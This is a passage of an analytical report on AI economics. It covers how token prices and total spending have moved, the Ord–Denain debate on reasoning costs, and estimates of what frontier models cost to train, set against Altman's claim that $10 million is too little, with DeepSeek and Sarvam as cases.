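The price also depends on how long the customer can wait. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges 40 percent less than the standard rate for background work that may take up to eight hours, and three times the standard rate for its "Ultrafast" service. A million output tokens can therefore cost $24 or $120. OpenAI has announced that Ultrafast will cost six times the standard rate from 1 March 2027.

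### The same performance, months later

By contrast, the price fell quickly for a customer who wanted no more than GPT-5.4 could do. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna roughly tied, at 51 points, on its Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-5.4 wrote 109 million output tokens to complete the index, which cost $1,635 at list prices. Luna wrote 125 million, which cost $750 at list prices and $150 after the 80 percent cut. The price of matching GPT-5.4 had therefore fallen about 11-fold in under five months. Under Altman's tenfold rule, it would have fallen about 2.5-fold.

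This leaves out input tokens, but GPT-5.4's input price was also 12.5 times Luna's after the cut. GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-5.6 Luna in September. The 12 million tokens in the table's monthly bill would cost $2 with GPT-6 Luna, compared with $55 with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI gives a similar estimate over a longer period. It says Luna performs about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of their cost per task, a 17-fold fall. That figure includes the price cut. At Luna's original price, the same tasks would have cost about 30% as much, so someone who made the comparison a day earlier would have found a fall of little more than threefold. The price of a given level of performance falls in large, irregular steps, so a yearly rate depends heavily on whether the period includes one.

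A large price difference between two current models can look like a fall in price over time. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* lists Muse Wonder, the larger of Meta's new models, at 44 points and $6.95 per task in November. Muse Ember, the cheaper one, scored 36 points at $0.14 per task, about a fiftieth of the cost, but the eight-point gap means it doesn't do the same work. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at its highest reasoning setting is a closer match for Ember, scoring 37 points at $2.39 per task, about 17 times Ember's cost.

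The last few points cost extra within a single model too. Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 points for $0.63 per task in September, and at 61 points for $0.95 on its maximum reasoning setting. (Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, so these scores are not comparable with the November ones.)

### Why bills rise as prices fall

Total spending is the price multiplied by the amount used, so it rises whenever use grows faster than the price falls. Suppose a company uses a billion tokens a month at $10 per million and pays $10,000. If the price falls tenfold, to $1 per million, and the company's use rises thirtyfold, to 30 billion tokens, its monthly bill triples to $30,000.

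A thirtyfold rise is easy to reach if several kinds of growth combine. Three times as many employees might use AI, each for twice as many tasks, with five times as many tokens per task.

The most distinctive of these is the rise in tokens per task. A chatbot answers a question once, while an agent may plan, run software, read the result and try again, and each step adds tokens. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, copies of a model that each take on part of the job. Toby Ord estimates that tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold between GPT-2 and the models of late 2025 on the software tests run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

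Customers also switch to better models, which can raise the cost of a task even when token prices stay the same. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost about $0.26 per task in July, by Artificial Analysis' estimate. By September, version 1.3 cost $0.55 at the same price per token. It scored ten points higher, but a budget based only on token prices would have missed the increase in cost. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) found that the version between them also had better results on agent tasks and a higher cost per task.

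People also tend to use more of something when it gets cheaper. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption by making steam power worth using in more places. The Jevons effect occurs when greater efficiency raises total consumption of a resource. If use grows by less than the efficiency gain, total consumption still falls, and economists call this a partial rebound.

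The strength of the response can be written as an elasticity, *e*:

use ∝ price^(−e), so spending ∝ price^(1−e)

If *e* is greater than 1, spending rises when the price falls. In the example, use rises thirtyfold as the price falls tenfold, so *e* = log 30 ÷ log 10, or about 1.5. But this estimate assumes the lower price caused all the extra use. Some of it would have come anyway, because better models can do jobs that earlier ones couldn't do at any price.

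Altman wrote in his essay that lower prices lead to much more use, which is consistent with his remark about AI hardware in Delhi, quoted by Storyboard18. The evidence so far supports the direction of his claim. Citing data from the business-expense company Ramp, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported in March that usage was surging as prices fell and that total corporate spending on AI was rising. Ramp's data can't separate the Jevons effect from other causes, since first-time buyers also add to the total.

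Spending doesn't have to rise in every line of work. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, predicted that the price of handling a customer service call with AI would approach one cent, according to Broadband Breakfast. If a company now pays ten cents a call for a million calls, its bill would fall from $100,000 to $10,000 at the same call volume. Customers would have to call ten times as often to cancel out the savings, and few would want to. Demand for programming and research has no such obvious limit, and agents use the most tokens on these tasks.

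Axios also warned that cheap AI might not last, because competition had pushed prices low enough to squeeze companies' profits. OpenAI expected to burn $14 billion in 2026. The warning was reasonable in March, just before two months of price rises. But prices for a given level of performance then fell sharply, in the same period that Anthropic reported its first operating profit.

### Ord's case that longer reasoning keeps costs high

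The price of tokens may matter less in future if each advance requires far more of them. Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that AI was heading in this direction.

Ord's argument concerns reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. RL turned ordinary language models into reasoning models. Ord argues that it made the models somewhat better at using a fixed number of tokens and also enabled them to make good use of far more tokens. In the example he analyzes, the reasoning became about 30 times longer, and the extra length produced most of the improvement.

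Early RL added only about 1 percent to the cost of training, but reasoning for 30 times as long makes each answer about 30 times as expensive. The cost of training is also spread over all the answers a model produces. If a developer spends $100 million on training, that adds 10 cents to each of a billion answers, or a tenth of a cent to each of 100 billion. If longer reasoning adds 30 cents to an answer, that amount stays the same however many answers the model produces.

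Developers could avoid this cost by doing more RL, so that the model needs less reasoning. Ord thinks this is an inefficient use of compute, citing two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME mathematics problems, 100 times more reasoning raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent, or about half as much. At that rate, RL would have to grow 10,000-fold to match 100-fold longer reasoning. The pattern held when OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, which improved results about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens.

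Tenfold increases in RL were affordable while it was a tiny part of training. If RL costs 1 percent as much as the earlier training, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost by only about 9 percent. Once RL costs as much as the earlier training, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord cites a chart from xAI which suggests that its Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025. He concludes that after perhaps one more cheap increase, longer reasoning would be the main way left to turn more computing power into better results, and that customers would pay for it each time they used a model.

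In December, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* looked for signs of this in METR's data. METR measures a task by how long it takes a human expert, and rates a model by the task length at which it succeeds in half its attempts. Ord divided the model's cost for a task of that length by the length itself to get an hourly rate to compare with a software engineer's $120.

At their most economical, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 per hour of human work, but they cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, its limit. Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour, which Ord considers "moderate evidence" that the cost of the best performance is rising exponentially.

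The sample was small, and Ord suspected that the figures for OpenAI's models were several times too high, because METR had estimated them from o1's prices. The method probably also exaggerates the cost because it uses the most an agent could spend on a task, and agents often succeed long before they spend that much. The dollar amounts are therefore weak evidence that AI costs as much as an engineer, though they do show how quickly cost can climb as a model nears the limit of its abilities.

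### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord for Epoch AI on 16 February 2026, three days before Altman's summit speech. Denain accepts much of Ord's argument, including that harder tasks often need more steps and that users must pay for them each time, but disagrees about how long the cost lasts. Ord's comparison of hourly rates used only models that were the best available when released, so it couldn't show how much cheaper the same ability later became.

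Denain's main example is the cost of reaching a given FrontierMath score, which fell roughly threefold during 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent. In December, GPT-5.2 reached that score at a low reasoning setting with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, at $14 per million compared with $4.40, but the total cost of output still fell from about $189 to $70, a factor of 2.7.

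The example isolates the quantity Ord was worried about. The token price more than tripled, but the answers still got cheaper because the newer model reasoned much more briefly. However, a threefold fall in eight months is only about fivefold a year, the bottom of the 5- to 10-fold range Denain gives for the general trend. At the top of that range, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

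Denain also doubts that RL is as inefficient as Ord calculated. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had few data points to estimate the slopes from. Better training methods can change those slopes. In one experiment, at a much smaller scale than o1, a newer RL method improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the training cost.

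Some of Denain's caveats support Ord's position. A model may need a minimum size to work well as a general agent, which would limit how far distillation can reduce costs. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do especially well on benchmarks, so the measured price falls may overstate the savings in real work.

Prices since February support Denain's view for abilities that models already had, such as matching GPT-5.4 or reaching a given FrontierMath score. Meta's Muse Spark models are closer to Ord's description, since both their scores and their cost per task rose. GPT-5.5 was a mixed case because it used fewer tokens per task, but each token cost more.

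One calculation can combine both arguments. Suppose a new ability requires 30 times as much reasoning as the one before it, and so costs 30 times as much when it appears. If the cost of a given ability falls tenfold a year, then after a year the new one still costs three times what the old one did, and it takes almost 18 months to reach the same price. If the cost falls fivefold a year, it takes a little over two years. A customer who can wait that long avoids nearly all of the extra cost, while one who needs each new ability as soon as it appears pays 30 times as much every time.

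## What it costs to build a frontier model

The company that creates a new AI ability has to pay the full cost before it can sell anything, while customers can wait for the price to fall. Altman says $10 million can't cover that cost. Whether he is right depends partly on which models count as frontier and which expenses count as part of building one.

### A frontier that moves

Altman has not said how good a model must be to count as frontier. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as frontier if, at its release, it was among the ten that had used the most computation in training. This rule works well for tracking costs because nobody has to judge quality, but it would make Altman's claim true almost by definition, since a cheap model could never qualify, however good it was. A fair test of his claim has to count the most capable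 models at a given date.

As training methods improve, a model of a given quality becomes cheaper to develop. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) puts the cost at about a third of what it was 12 months earlier. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million. At that rate of improvement, $10 million would have paid for an equally good model from about the middle of 2024. By Altman's visit to New Delhi in February 2026, the cost would have been about $1.6 million.

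Meanwhile, the best models have become more expensive to train. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of a frontier run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The two trends together give the cost of matching an older frontier:

cost of matching the frontier of L years ago = cost of a frontier run today ÷ (2.4 × 3)^L

If a frontier training run costs $1 billion, as their trend projects for the start of 2027, then $10 million would buy a model that matches the frontier of about 2.3 years earlier. This lag isn't very sensitive to how fast methods improve. It would be 2.9 years if they improved only twofold a year, and 1.9 years if they improved fivefold.

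Epoch AI also found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. But that finding is about the hardware needed to run a model, and a model that runs on one card can still be very expensive to train.

### What GPT-4 cost

People quote very different figures for the cost of the same model because they may mean the final training run, the development cost or the price of the chips. Cottier and colleagues estimated all three for GPT-4.

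A developer that owns its chips can use them again after a run, so the researchers charged each run only for the value the hardware lost while the run lasted. They assumed that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value each year as better chips come out. For a run of less than a year, this is approximately:

hardware cost of a run ≈ value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32

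A three-month run therefore uses up about 8 percent of the hardware's value. Electricity adds a little more.

| Cost of GPT-4 | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Hardware value used up, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Hardware over the whole project | Adds experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning | $90 million |
| Development cost | Adds staff and the remaining electricity | About $140–190 million |
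| Buying the hardware | Chips, servers and networking | $800 million |

The development cost in the table follows from their finding that hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the total for the four models they studied in detail. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent. The staff figures are rough because the researchers had to guess how much time each of the 284 people credited on GPT-4 spent on it. They left out the cost of acquiring data and building the data center, so the true total was probably higher.

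By this method, the runs cost about twice as much on average at cloud rental prices as on owned hardware.

The $10 million budget that Altman first dismissed in June 2023 would have covered about a quarter of the cost of GPT-4's final training run and perhaps 5 to 7 percent of its development cost.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost much more. Epoch AI estimated that its final training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, the low ends $130 million, and the high ends $1.2 billion.

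The cost of the final training run is the measure most favorable to the case against Altman's claim that a frontier model can't be built for $10 million. If that run alone costs more than $10 million, so does the whole project.

### The argument behind the claim

Altman has never set out his reasoning in full, but his remarks fit an argument with four steps:

1. A frontier model has to be roughly as capable as the best current models.
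2. Reaching that level takes a certain minimum amount of computation.
3. That much computation costs far more than $10 million.
4. Experiments and staff add to the bill.

Altman's conclusion that no one can build a frontier model for $10 million would hold even without counting experiments and staff, which only add to the cost. It would be wrong if a model could count as frontier without matching the leading ones, or if a team could match them with very little computation.

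Altman was talking about general-purpose models, and he has praised India's specialized ones. His claim doesn't rule out that a developer might build the best model for Indian languages or for reading X-rays without matching the leaders at everything. Most customers also never need the most capable general model. Both points matter to a government deciding whether a small AI budget is worth spending.

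It is harder to say how close to the leaders a model must be to count as frontier. If matching the best of a year ago is enough, then by the formula above a $390 million run would cost about a seventh as much, or $54 million. A $10 million model would qualify only if the definition included models almost two years behind.

### Whether cleverness can replace computation

Small teams have sometimes reduced the minimum computation needed to train a frontier model. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek trained its V3 model with a tenth of the computation of Meta's Llama 3, the next best open model. It did so by compressing the key-value cache, improving the mixture-of-experts design and training the model to predict several tokens at once.

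In an essay on whether poorer companies can keep up, Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of chips may even help a team innovate. A company with enormous training runs tends to stick to proven methods because a failed run is so expensive. A smaller company can more easily risk trying an idea that might save a lot of computation.

But new methods spread. DeepSeek published its techniques, so a richer competitor can use them in a much larger run. When everyone shares an efficiency gain, any given level of ability becomes cheaper, but the small team doesn't catch up. To match GPT-4.5's estimated $390 million run with $10 million, a team would need methods 39 times as efficient as OpenAI's. At a threefold gain per year, that is more than three years of progress, which the team would have to keep secret. With an advantage as large as DeepSeek's over Llama 3, the run would still cost $39 million.

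Rich companies are also better able to find improvements, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it at scale takes many chips. The essay gives this as one reason AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments.

This reply is strong but not conclusive, because a discovery could still make training 40 times cheaper, and a small team could make that discovery first. Altman's claim is a judgment about what is likely under current methods.

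### What $10 million rents

The cost of computation is easier to pin down. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert between operations and dollars with a formula that also works in reverse:

operations = (budget ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second, about 9.89 × 10^14 for an H100 at the usual precision. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that training achieves.

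At $2 an hour, $10 million rents an H100 for 5 million hours. That is enough for about 2,300 chips for 90 days. At 40 percent utilization, they perform:

5,000,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 7.1 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, nearly three times as many, and that training GPT-4o mini took between 10^24 and 10^25. So $10 million might have covered the final training run of a good small model from 2024, though OpenAI built that model with the help of a research budget in the billions.

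$10 million would not come close to paying for a training run as large as GPT-4.5's. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips and the length of the run gives about 185 million chip-hours, 37 times what $10 million would rent. That budget would rent all of the run's chips for between two and five days. At 40 percent utilization, the full run would take about 2.6 × 10^26 operations.

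The table shows how the result changes if the rental price or the utilization differs by a factor of two. The last two columns give the cost of repeating each run at its estimated size.

| Price per chip-hour | Utilization | Operations for $10 million | GPT-4-sized run | GPT-4.5-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 80% | 2.8 × 10^25 | $7 million | $90 million |
| $1 | 40% | 1.4 × 10^25 | $14 million | $180 million |
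| $2 | 40% | 7.1 × 10^24 | $28 million | $370 million |
| $2 | 20% | 3.6 × 10^24 | $56 million | $730 million |
| $4 | 40% | 3.6 × 10^24 | $56 million | $730 million |
| $4 | 20% | 1.8 × 10^24 | $110 million | $1.5 billion |

These differences determine whether GPT-4 fits within the budget, which it does in the most favorable row. GPT-4.5 costs nine times the budget even in that row.

The favorable row, which assumes $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilization, is also unrealistic. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and a utilization of 15 to 35 percent for the main part of training. At those values, $10 million buys between 1.8 × 10^24 and 8.3 × 10^24 operations, so the row's estimate is near the optimistic end. Training with less precise numbers raises the peak speed in their formula by about half. But reinforcement learning uses chips much less efficiently, because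 most of the time goes to generating answers. For that stage, they assume a utilization of 5 to 20 percent in the article and 1 to 10 percent in its appendix.

The $2 price dates from 2024. Chips that do more work per dollar have since come out, but according to Tunguz, the price of computing power was rising in 2026. It is unclear whether a small team could now get the same amount of computing for less.

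It is harder to estimate the size of newer frontier runs because developers rarely publish how much computation they use. If the trend that Cottier and colleagues found continued, a frontier run would cost about $1 billion at the start of 2027, enough to rent about 7 × 10^26 operations at the same price and utilization. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has historically increased training computation about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, although GPT-5 broke the pattern. A run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would take 2 × 10^27 operations and cost about $2.8 billion. Both figures are extrapolations, not estimates for a particular model.

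### Starting from someone else's model

A team could avoid most of this cost by downloading an open-weight model and spending its $10 million on reinforcement learning instead of training a model from scratch.

In 2024, $10 million could plausibly have paid for the step from an ordinary model to the best reasoning model in the world. Epoch AI assumed that the extra training for OpenAI's early reasoning models, including o1, used between 1 and 30 percent as much computation as training the models they were built on, presumably GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It estimated that training GPT-4o took 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 operations. For the middle of that range, the extra training would have cost between $0.3 million and $9 million at $2 an hour and 40 percent utilization, or up to $38 million at the 10 percent utilization more typical of reinforcement learning.

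This is probably the best case against Altman's claim, but the team would have needed to start from something as good as GPT-4o, whose final training run cost between $14 million and $70 million by the same arithmetic. An open-weight model is free to download only because its developer has already paid to train it. A team that starts with one hasn't trained a foundation model itself, the task Altman called hopeless in 2023.

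Reinforcement learning also makes up a larger share of training now than in the first reasoning models, where Ord described it as a tiny part. A team with $10 million can still do the kind of reinforcement learning that produced o1, but leading developers now do far more of it.

### Experiments and staff

Before the final training run, a developer tests ideas in smaller models, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with the total that three companies spent on computing for research and development.

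| Company | Period of spending | Research and development computing | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI's total is an estimate. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their totals when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, though Z.ai's figure covers only computing services it bought from others. The shares in the last column are all estimates because none of the three companies published the cost of its final runs.

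Epoch AI based the OpenAI total on financial documents that the company showed investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw, which included forecasts for the last three months of the year. OpenAI reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but it spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years, which would mean OpenAI bought $2 billion of research computing in 2024. Final runs accounted for about 12 percent of the total if the right number is one year and about 8 percent if it is three, so the guess makes little difference.

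If a team with $10 million divided its budget as OpenAI did, it would have about $1 million for the final training run, or $2.3 million with MiniMax's split. Either split would leave nothing for staff. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a researcher or engineer at a leading company costs about $330,000 a year, so a team of 15 would use up about half the budget in a year. Salaries are lower in India, but a team that hopes to compete with OpenAI would have to keep people whom OpenAI might want to hire.

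It's not entirely fair to charge a single model for all of a company's research, since one experiment may help several later models or none. Cottier and colleagues counted only the computing that went toward a particular model, and assumed this total was 1.2 to 4 times the computing used in the final run. On that basis, a $10 million computing budget would leave $2.5 million to $8.3 million for the final run.

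Followers can also learn from the leaders' experiments without paying for them. Denain and Wu list several ways: reading papers and hearing rumors, training on a leading model's outputs, studying how it behaves, or just knowing that something is possible. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation.

If followers save much of the cost this way, they should be able to devote a larger share of their computing to final runs. MiniMax's 22.6 percent fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3 percent is close to OpenAI's share. Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from its Hailuo video generator, whose training cost is very uncertain. Without Hailuo, the share drops to 12.2 percent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, which seems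 right given that it covers only three companies and the estimates have such wide margins of error.

Even if copying were free, it would only help a team match models that already exist.

### What the leading companies have spent

Outsiders relied on leaks and estimates until Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, on 26 October. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of it went to research and development and that an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers.

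Anthropic therefore spent more than $4.4 billion on research computing in six months. That is over $24 million a day, or $10 million in less than ten hours.

Spending has risen further since. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount in 2025. Both companies' totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate what it costs to create models.

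The prospectus also provides a check on earlier estimates. Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. The total was based on the company's "optimistic" projection of a $5.2 billion loss, but Anthropic's accounts later showed an operating loss of more than $8 billion. The two loss figures don't count the same expenses, but the gap suggests that estimates from leaked projections can be too low.

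| Spending | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, final run | $40 million | Estimate (Cottier and colleagues) |
| GPT-4.5, final run | About $390 million | Middle of estimated ranges (Epoch AI) |
| OpenAI, research computing, 2024 | About $5 billion | Estimate from press reports (Epoch AI) |
| Anthropic, research computing, 2025 | $4.1 billion | Estimate from press reports (Epoch AI) |
| Anthropic, all computing, first half of 2026 | $8.945 billion | Disclosed in the prospectus (EconoTimes) |
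| Anthropic, research computing, first half of 2026 | More than $4.4 billion | Calculated from the reported split (Downing) |
| OpenAI, all computing, 2026 | $50 billion | Testimony by its president (Epoch AI) |

None of these amounts is the price of building a data center. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion, with another $0.9 billion a year to operate it. A developer can avoid paying that itself by renting computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million because it rented most of its computing. Quoting the cost of a data center as the cost of a model therefore exaggerates the case for Altman's claim.

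But renting at this scale involves long commitments. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its frontier models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts in the October filing, 70 percent of which Anthropic can't cancel. By the amended filing of 10 November, its purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, mostly for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. Much of this capacity will serve customers, and Anthropic has begun spending some of the money on equipment for its own data centers.

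The leading companies may spend more than a frontier model requires. With plenty of money, they may run wasteful experiments or pay for speed, and a more careful company might get the same model for less. Their billions of dollars in research spending are therefore weaker evidence for Altman's claim than the cost of the final training run, which a competitor has to match unless it has better methods or someone else's model to build on.

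MiniMax and Z.ai had much less money than the leading companies, were behind the frontier, and could learn from the leaders' work. They still spent 14 and 22 times $10 million on research computing in a year. Each company's budget covered several models, so a single model could have cost far less than the total.

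## What $10 million or less has built

Critics of Altman's claim usually point to DeepSeek rather than MiniMax or Z.ai. DeepSeek reported a cost of less than $6 million for the final training run of a model that led to a later model that rivaled OpenAI's best.

### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose mixture-of-experts model, in December 2024. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company counted 2.788 million chip-hours of training on the H800, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. It assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

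2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

Nearly all of those hours went to pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took a cluster of 2,048 chips less than two months.

The reported number of hours is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to independently predict about 2.5 million hours for a model like V3. A simpler calculation also supports the figure. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The chips could do that in the reported hours at about 35 percent of their peak speed, which is high but realistic.

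In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained from V3's base model with reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each training question, and training made the better ones more likely. This raised a first version's success rate on AIME mathematics problems from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in September 2025, lists 147,000 chip-hours for this stage, or $294,000 at the same rental price. Of that, $202,000 went to the first version of the model, $10,000 to creating training examples and $82,000 to R1 itself. Together, V3 and R1 cost about $5.9 million.

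DeepSeek said that V3's figure leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments" (an ablation changes one part of a design to see what that part contributes). It also tested R1's methods on a smaller model, using other chips, but gave no cost for that work. Neither figure includes salaries or the purchase of chips.

V3's total also seems to leave out the cost of training a model in the R1 series, whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's last stage of training. DeepSeek counted only 5,000 chip-hours for that stage, too few to include training the other model if it was anything like R1.

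### Whether V3 and R1 were frontier models

DeepSeek compared its models with the best American ones of the time. The table shows the percentage of questions or tasks that each model got right.

| Test | V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
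| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

V3 was a frontier model only if reasoning models are excluded. It was roughly level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which weren't reasoning models, but it solved only half as many of the AIME problems as the full o1, which OpenAI had released earlier that month.

R1 has a better claim to be a frontier model. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and software, scored slightly lower in science and did worse on factual questions. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from China. But R1 also did well in blind votes by users of Chatbot Arena. On 24 January 2025, it shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in a ranking that adjusts for writing style.

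R1 was therefore a frontier model when it came out, unless the term covers only the single best model. It didn't stay one for long, because OpenAI had already demonstrated o3-preview and would release o3 in April.

### Two readings of the DeepSeek figures

Critics of Altman began sharing the video of his 2023 answer again within days of R1's release. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless' competing* (2025) quotes the entrepreneur Arnaud Bertrand, who called the answer "pretty hilarious in retrospect". The site noted that people disputed the $5.6 million figure but concluded that DeepSeek had trained a frontier model at a disruptively low cost.

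Tom's Hardware gives a broader version of the original question than Outlook Business does, reporting that the investor asked whether three very smart engineers with $10 million could build "something truly substantial". After his "hopeless" remark, Altman added that it was the investor's "job to try anyway". DeepSeek did build something substantial, though with many more than three engineers.

Some later reports made R1 look even cheaper by comparing the $294,000 cost of one added stage of training with the cost of a whole model. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water on big tech’s massive AI spending* compared it with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a new model could cost more than $100 billion. CTV News compared it with Altman's 2023 statement that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million.

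R1's extra training was cheap, but it may not have been much cheaper than OpenAI's. The extra training behind OpenAI's first reasoning models, which is a fairer comparison, may have cost between $0.3 million and $9 million.

Altman's defenders reply that the final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated, but estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation as o1.

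Even without those estimates, the development cost almost certainly exceeded $10 million. Of a $10 million budget, $4.1 million would remain after the $5.9 million for the two models. DeepSeek credits more than 150 people on R1, and Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher there earns $100,000 to $200,000 a year. At those rates, $4.1 million would pay 150 people for between seven and fourteen weeks, with nothing left for experiments. Not everyone credited worked on R1 full time, but V3 needed staff too.

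DeepSeek wasn't working on a small budget either. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying "Money has never been the problem for us". He said the problem was restrictions on advanced chips.

DeepSeek showed that $10 million could cover the final training run of a frontier model in January 2025, which many people had thought impossible. It did not show that a company could develop one from start to finish for that amount. Altman called R1 impressive "for the price" but said computing power mattered more than ever.

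### Sarvam and India's public funding

The Indian company Sarvam AI presented two models at the February 2026 summit, one with 30 billion parameters and one with 105 billion. The company says in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that it trained both from scratch in India, on computing provided under the government's IndiaAI Mission. It used 16 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 12 trillion for the larger.

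By a rough estimate, pre-training the smaller model, which uses 2.4 billion parameters per token, took about 2.3 × 10^23 operations. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilization, that much computing would cost about $320,000. The larger model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. If it used all of them, its pre-training would have cost about $10.6 million. Pre-training both models therefore probably cost well under $10 million.

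This leaves out staff, experiments, reinforcement learning and the creation of training data. NVIDIA's *Global Public Sector* reports that Sarvam trained on more than 4,096 H100 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, $10 million would rent 4,096 of them for about 51 days.

Sarvam also had public help. Open Source For You (2026) puts the IndiaAI Mission's budget at 10,372 crore rupees, or roughly $1.2 billion, which covers much more than Sarvam's training. TelecomTalk reported that when the government announced a shared computing facility with 18,693 chips in early 2025, it promised to rent them for less than 100 rupees ($1.16) an hour each after a 40 percent subsidy. The full price would be about $1.93, and the government pays the difference, but a model still needs the same amount of computing. At the subsidized price, $10 million would rent 4,096 chips for 88 days instead of 51.

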